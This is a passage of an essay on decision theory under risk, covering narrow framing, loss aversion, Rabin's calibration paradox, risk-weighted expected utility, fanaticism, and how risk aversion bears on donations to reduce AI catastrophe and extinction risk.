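But narrow framing can lead to worse mistakes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people made two choices together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

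*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) models agents who sort their risks into groups and evaluate each group separately, and finds that any nontrivial grouping violates dominance. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests a simple psychological reason, though not a justification, for why people group risks anyway: the outcomes of the gamble at hand come to mind more easily than levels of background wealth.

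### Gains and losses instead of final wealth

People may care about changes in their wealth as well as its final level. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that the axioms of expected utility don't specify whether outcomes are total wealth or income. They construct a utility function over income under which an agent at any wealth level will risk $100 only for a gain of at least $149, but will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412. Rabin's theorem rules out this combination for utility over final wealth.

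Bleichrodt and colleagues tested 77 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam to find out which assumption fails. Each student received €10 for taking part, and two students per session played out one of their choices for real. 88% of the students refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11.

The researchers then corrected for probability weighting. For each student, they measured the probability of winning that rank-dependent utility would weight at exactly one half. The average was 63%, which gives the bet an expected value of about €3.20. If rank-dependent weighting explained the original refusals, most students should have accepted this better bet, but 74% refused it. Prospect theory allows different weights for gains and losses. With that correction, the average probability was 52%, and 87% of students refused the bet.

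A last pair of questions presented the same final amounts in two ways. In the first, the students received money and then chose whether to risk losing €10. In the second, they chose between a sure gain of €10 and a chance of gaining €21. In the first version 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second. A theory in which only final wealth matters predicts no difference.

Bleichrodt and colleagues' results show that loss aversion clearly contributes to Rabin's paradox and that rank-dependent weighting can't explain most of the refusals. They don't support the paper's conclusion that loss aversion is the only cause. The first correction reduced refusals from 88% to 74%, a statistically significant drop, and many students remained cautious when they had nothing to lose. Some of these students may have treated the sure €10 as their starting point and seen €0 as a loss. If not, their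 caution is a problem for prospect theory too, because Cox and Sadiraj show that small refusals among gains alone, if they are widespread enough, lead to absurd conclusions for any theory with a concave value function for gains.

Reference dependence also needs narrow framing to explain why people reject small bets. Mu and colleagues modeled an agent with standard prospect theory parameters who evaluates a bet together with background risk. The agent accepted a −$100/+$110 bet once the standard deviation of the background risk reached a threshold between $434 and $611, depending on the distribution.

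Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, proposes a model in which the penalty on losses shrinks as the range of outcomes grows. The agent can refuse an even chance of gaining or losing an arbitrarily small sum ε and still accept an even chance of losing a fixed sum K or gaining G, once G is large enough. The proof is that the penalty on losing K falls to zero as G grows, so the gain eventually outweighs it.

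This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one of the axioms assumes that the penalty falls to zero, as Charles-Cadogan acknowledges. The small gamble in the theorem is also exactly fair, so any risk-averse agent refuses it, whereas Rabin's premise is that the agent refuses a favourable gamble. And ordinary loss aversion already avoids Rabin's conclusion.

None of this makes it rational to judge a bet by gains and losses. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that it is widely, though not universally, considered irrational to let framing determine the reference point, and more irrational than weighting probabilities. If they are right about why people refuse the bets, the refusals are harder to defend. Armendt is more sympathetic to treating gains and losses differently. Buchak argues that a rational agent can care about the strategy they take towards their goals, and Armendt replies that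 a strategy has a starting point. It could be reasonable to treat losses from that point differently from gains, even if many of the ways people choose the point are unreasonable. REU does not allow for this distinction, because it applies the same risk function on both sides of any starting point.

### Small bets over a lifetime

Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, asks how broad framing affects REU when the other risks are the agent's own future choices. The example comes from Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets.

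REU seems to fit this pattern. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the agent values one bet at −$25 and refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, but three are worth about +$9.40, so the agent accepts them. A hundred bets have an average payoff of $5,000 and are worth about $4,155, because this agent's REU is the mean minus half the expected gap between two draws. Buchak proved that the value per bet approaches the expected utility of a single bet as the number of repetitions grows.

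But people do face hundreds of small risks, one at a time. Suppose the colleague gets the offer once a day for a hundred days. A resolute agent, who chooses the best overall plan and sticks to it, accepts every day. A sophisticated agent predicts their own later choices and works backwards. On the last day only one bet remains, so the agent will refuse it. The day 99 bet is then effectively a single bet too, so the agent will also refuse that one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first day. This agent refuses all hundred bets, gives up an almost certain profit, and would pay up to about $4,155 at the start to be forced to accept them.

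Many critics of expected utility defend resolute choice to avoid such losses. Thoma combines it with a common principle about framing, that a good decision should approximate the one the agent would make if they considered everything relevant. For a resolute REU agent, every other risky choice in life is relevant, because the risk function makes the value of each gamble depend on the others. A lifetime of small and mostly independent gambles resembles Samuelson's hundred bets, so the agent should treat each gamble roughly as an expected-utility maximizer would. The refusals of small gambles that motivated REU are then mistakes.

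Buchak could allow agents to frame their choices more narrowly, but Thoma replies that the risk function would then explain very little. For example, suppose a commuter can cycle to work in a predictable time or take a train that may be early or late, with the same utilities as in Samuelson's bet. REU recommends cycling if the commuter plans two days at a time, and the train if they plan three. The risk function is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself represent a steady character trait such as prudence. Relaxing the demand for resolute choice has a similar effect, since the same agent may then accept all, some or none of the bets.

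Buchak had addressed related objections in a 2015 reply to the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and R. A. Briggs. According to Thoma, Buchak accepts, with a slight qualification, that a gamble's value in REU depends on the larger gamble it belongs to. Buchak also argues that an agent whose sophisticated choices lead to a loss need not be instrumentally irrational. This defends the agent's rationality but doesn't settle how many days the commuter should consider at once. Buchak could insist that the risk function describes an attitude to one's life as a whole. That would restore a steady attitude to risk, but Buchak would then have to concede that the colleague should have taken Samuelson's bet.

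Thoma's argument is weaker for large gambles. A choice of career or a risky operation may outweigh everything else at stake in a person's life, and people face too few such choices for good and bad luck to average out. In those cases, an REU agent who frames choices as broadly as possible can still be much more cautious than an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities.

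## Risk aversion as an answer to long-shot arguments about AI

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a chance of some large enough good, however small that chance is. Anyone who maximizes expected value without limit has to accept it, because a large enough prize makes up for any odds. The standard illustration is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical amount of good in return. If you give the promise any credence, maximizing expected value seems to require handing over the wallet.

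Some people argue that an AI catastrophe could destroy a future containing a vast number of lives, so even a tiny chance that one person's work on AI risk averts it would outweigh any surer good that person could do. A risk-averse agent seems able to answer this argument easily by preferring the surer good.

The long shot in these arguments is the chance that one more donation or one more researcher prevents an AI catastrophe. Many people who study AI put the chance of the catastrophe itself at several percent or more.

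Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the gap with figures for extinction from any cause, not just AI. Humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of going extinct within a century, and a large donation lowers that chance by 1 in 100,000. A long happy future would contain 10¹⁹ years of very happy life, with ten billion people alive at any one time for a billion years. That future has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, but the donation is still worth about a billion happy years in expectation. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years.

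Even if the donation reduces the risk of extinction, it might hardly change the chance of an astronomically good future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing extinction may mostly lead to futures only slightly better than extinction.

### Tiny chances under a risk function

An expected-value maximizer prefers a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of a prize V to one sure unit of value if V is more than 10¹⁰. An REU agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to value gives that chance a weight of 10⁻²⁰, so V must be more than 10²⁰. This agent turns down a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of Pettigrew's long happy future but accepts if the future is a hundred times larger, so REU raises the prize needed for fanaticism but doesn't prevent it.

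Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that the same is true of any risk function that gives small chances some weight, and Buchak acknowledges the point. The delay can also be short. An agent with r(p) = p^1.1 is cautious enough to refuse a −$100/+$110 bet when wealth is certain, yet the required prize rises only from 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹.

One way to remove fanaticism is to put a bound on utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a billion sure units, no chance below one in a billion can beat a sure unit. But large differences in value disappear near the bound. Baker's example uses the utility function 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100 and so makes a 49% chance of 100,000 worth less than a 51% chance of 10,000. The example concerns uncertainty between moral theories, but the arithmetic is the same for ordinary gambles.

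A bound also fits badly with the moral view behind many long-shot arguments, on which each extra happy life adds as much value as the last. A defender can reply that the bound expresses caution about value and doesn't imply that later lives matter less. But expected utility theory already explains risk aversion this way, and REU was supposed to improve on that explanation. Rabin's agent already has bounded utility, which makes the agent immune to fanaticism but also unwilling to risk $2,310 on a coin flip for any prize.

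The alternative is a risk function that ignores small chances, with r(p) = 0 below some cutoff. Buchak can't easily accept this because, as Easwaran explains, Buchak requires r to be strictly increasing so that every possible improvement counts for something. With a cutoff of one in a billion, an agent sees no benefit in a free one-in-two-billion chance of a wonderful outcome. Baker lists further objections to ignoring small chances, including that it leads either to violations of dominance or to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

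Baker also mentions a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and otherwise a prize of one penny. Someone who ignores all tiny chances treats it as a sure penny. A risk function with a cutoff only near zero avoids this mistake, because the cutoff doesn't affect the chance of getting at least the penny, which is close to 1. But a convex r makes the agent more fanatical about enormous losses, even though it makes the agent less fanatical about enormous gains. With r(p) = p², a tiny chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of about twice its probability.

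### How steep the risk function can be

An agent with a steeper risk function needs a larger prize to accept a long shot. With r(p) = p³, the agent prefers a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of a prize to one sure unit only if the prize exceeds 10³⁰ units. But the same r applies to ordinary gambles, so the agent would also prefer one sure unit to a 10% chance of 999.

Rabin's theorem constrains the utility function by varying wealth and holding the probabilities fixed. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, do the reverse to constrain the risk function. In an experiment in Atlanta, participants chose nine times between two bets. The riskier bet paid $14 with probability p. The safer bet paid $14 with a probability ten percentage points lower, and $4 with a probability of 20%. Only p changed, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. The safer bet was always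 worth 60 cents less on average.

An REU agent with linear utility takes the safer bet only if

4[r(p + 0.1) − r(p)] ≥ 10[r(p) − r(p − 0.1)].

Each extra tenth of probability must therefore add at least 2.5 times as much weight as the tenth before it. If the agent takes the safer bet all nine times, these increases compound, so r(½) is at most about 0.01. The agent must then prefer a sure $1,000 to an even chance of $98,000.

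After allowing for random mistakes, Cox and colleagues estimate that 74% of participants had this pattern of preferences under one payment scheme and 81% under another. In similar experiments in Atlanta, Magdeburg and Calcutta, the estimates were all above 50%. An agent with r(p) = p² takes the safer bet only when p is 10%, so this risk function is far too mild to match most participants.

A defender of REU can attribute the caution to the utility function. If $14 is worth less than twice as much as $4, even an expected-utility maximizer takes the safer bet every time. But Rabin's theorem is a problem for a utility function over final wealth that curves so sharply over a few dollars.

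Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) prove a more extreme result in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*. They build on Rabin and compare one of their conditions with Safra and Segal's. They study theories of inequality that weight each person's well-being by how well off that person is compared with others. Buchak has defended such a theory by analogy with REU. Replacing 10,000 people with 10,000 equally likely states of the world gives the same mathematics as REU.

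Take two states that are next to each other in rank and have the same value. A trade adds 1 to one of them and subtracts 0.9 from the other, without changing the order of the remaining states. The agent refuses only if the better state's weight is less than 0.9 times the worse state's. An agent who refuses such a trade at every pair of adjacent ranks must have weights that fall by more than a tenth at each step from worst to best. Over 5,000 steps, they fall by a factor of at least

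1/0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6.13 × 10²²⁸.

Each state in the better half therefore has negligible weight compared with the state 5,000 ranks below it. The agent must refuse an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 1.23 × 10²²⁹.

The premise is weaker than the closest equivalent of Safra and Segal's because each trade affects only two states and the agent has to refuse it from only one starting distribution at each pair of ranks. Nebel and Stefánsson note that the rank-weighted theories they discuss can't satisfy Safra and Segal's condition over a wide enough range.

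The obvious reply is to use milder weights. With r(p) = p², the weights are in the proportions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, starting from the best state. The agent refuses the trade at the nine pairs among the ten best states and accepts it at the other 9,990, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow. Nebel and Stefánsson find these weights strange as an account of inequality, because they imply much more concern about differences between the very best off than about differences lower down. As an account of risk, they are strange in the same way, but they do make the agent most cautious about rare best outcomes, such as those of long shots. If the risk function were steep enough for the agent to refuse the trade at every pair, practically any long shot for a good outcome would be worthless, but the agent would also reject that excellent coin flip.

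### Modest projects in an uncertain world

Safra and Segal's theorem doesn't apply directly to moral value. It derives absurd refusals of gambles from a sharply curved utility function for money, but the utility function of someone who counts every life equally is linear in lives. Wide background risk still removes most of the effect of the risk function r, whether outcomes are measured in money or lives, and anyone trying to do good faces a great deal of such risk.

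Suppose one project saves one life for certain, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to lives saved, the riskier project is worth 0.002 lives on its own, so the agent picks the safe one. Now suppose that unrelated events will also save or end some number of lives, with every number in a range of a million equally likely. By the method used earlier for money, risk aversion now lowers the riskier project's value by only about 0.004 lives, from its expected value of 2 to about 1.996, so the agent picks it.

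Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming REU. Tarsney argues that, given enough background uncertainty, stochastic dominance supports most of the plausible recommendations of expected-value reasoning while avoiding most of its pitfalls, such as Pascal's Mugging. Mu and colleagues use the same mechanism for money. It gives a risk-averse donor a reason to fund promising research with a modest chance of success, but not to accept every argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

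Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues from repeated choices instead, much as Thoma does. All but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value every time when they consider a long series of moral decisions. The argument is weaker for extinction, because extinction can happen only once.

A donor might instead care about the difference they personally make rather than how well the world goes overall. Philosophers call a cautious version of this attitude difference-making risk aversion. Under it, the riskier project is again worth 0.002, because background events no longer matter. But a group of such donors can do much less good than they could have done. For example, suppose 1,000 donors can each either do one unit of good for certain or fund a research project, with a different project for each donor. Exactly one project will succeed and produce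 100,000 units, but nobody knows which. With r(p) = p², each donor values a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 units at 0.1 and chooses the sure unit. Together they do 1,000 units of good, when funding all the projects would have produced 100,000 for certain.

### Efforts to prevent extinction

Much of the uncertainty about the world's value is about whether humanity survives. So an effort to prevent extinction, unlike the modest project, isn't independent of that background uncertainty, and its possible benefit isn't small by comparison. We therefore can't assume that REU will agree with expected value here, but that doesn't always help someone who wants to resist the long-shot argument.

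Suppose the future has value V with probability P and no value otherwise, and an effort raises P by a tiny amount δ. By the formula for REU's local utility, the effort raises REU by about r′(P) × δ × V. With r(p) = p², the increase is 2P × δ × V. The increase is proportional to δ rather than δ² because the effort adds to an existing chance of a great future. The table shows how large V must be for a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ to beat one sure unit.

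| Chance of a great future without the effort | Value needed with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 × 10⁹ |
| 50% | 10¹⁰ |
| 10% | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1% | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0 | 10²⁰ |

An expected-value maximizer needs V to exceed 10¹⁰ in every row. If a great future is already more likely than not, risk aversion strengthens the case for the effort. Ignoring chances below one in a billion matters only in the last row. Risk aversion weakens the case only when a great future is unlikely, and even at 1 in 100,000 the required value is far below Pettigrew's 10¹⁹. The required value rises to 10²⁰ for someone who starts with no chance of a great future, or who considers only the difference they make.

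This leaves out futures worse than extinction, which are central to Pettigrew's argument. The model includes a long miserable future that is as bad as the long happy one is good, with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely by the same proportion. An expected-value maximizer accepts this because the happy future is a hundred times likelier than the miserable one. With r(p) = p², though, the happy future has a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ and the miserable one about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 2,000 times as much.

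Pettigrew finds that for r(p) = p^k with k above 1.5, hastening extinction ranks above doing nothing, and doing nothing ranks above preventing extinction. An agent with k = 1.5 would take 36 units for certain over a 50% chance of 100, which isn't extreme caution. Pettigrew doesn't take a position on what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject the moral assumptions behind this ranking. The argument relies on the shape of r and doesn't use calibration results.

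This result depends heavily on the long happy future being improbable. Suppose that future is still a hundred times likelier than the miserable one, and ignore the much less valuable futures in between. With r(p) = p², preventing extinction raises REU if the square of the happy future's probability is greater than the miserable future's probability, which is true once the happy future has more than about a 1% chance. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough. Someone who expects a good future if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe can therefore be quite risk averse and still want to prevent one.

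Pettigrew also argues that even people who aren't risk averse should choose cautiously here, because the choice affects others who are. Pettigrew adapts Buchak's principle that, when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most cautious reasonable attitude. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that our choices can determine which people exist and what attitudes they have. They imagine a parent who can either have a child now, whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, whose life is sure to be satisfactory. The first child would grow up risk averse and the second risk seeking, so whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice.

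Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's other objection is more practical and applies even to a strongly risk-averse agent. Hastening extinction may not be the best way to prevent a miserable future, and they suggest working directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, and violent attempts could make a miserable future more likely. A risk-averse donor who accepts this objection still has reason to work on AI, but would give more weight than a risk-neutral donor to preventing its use for lasting oppression.
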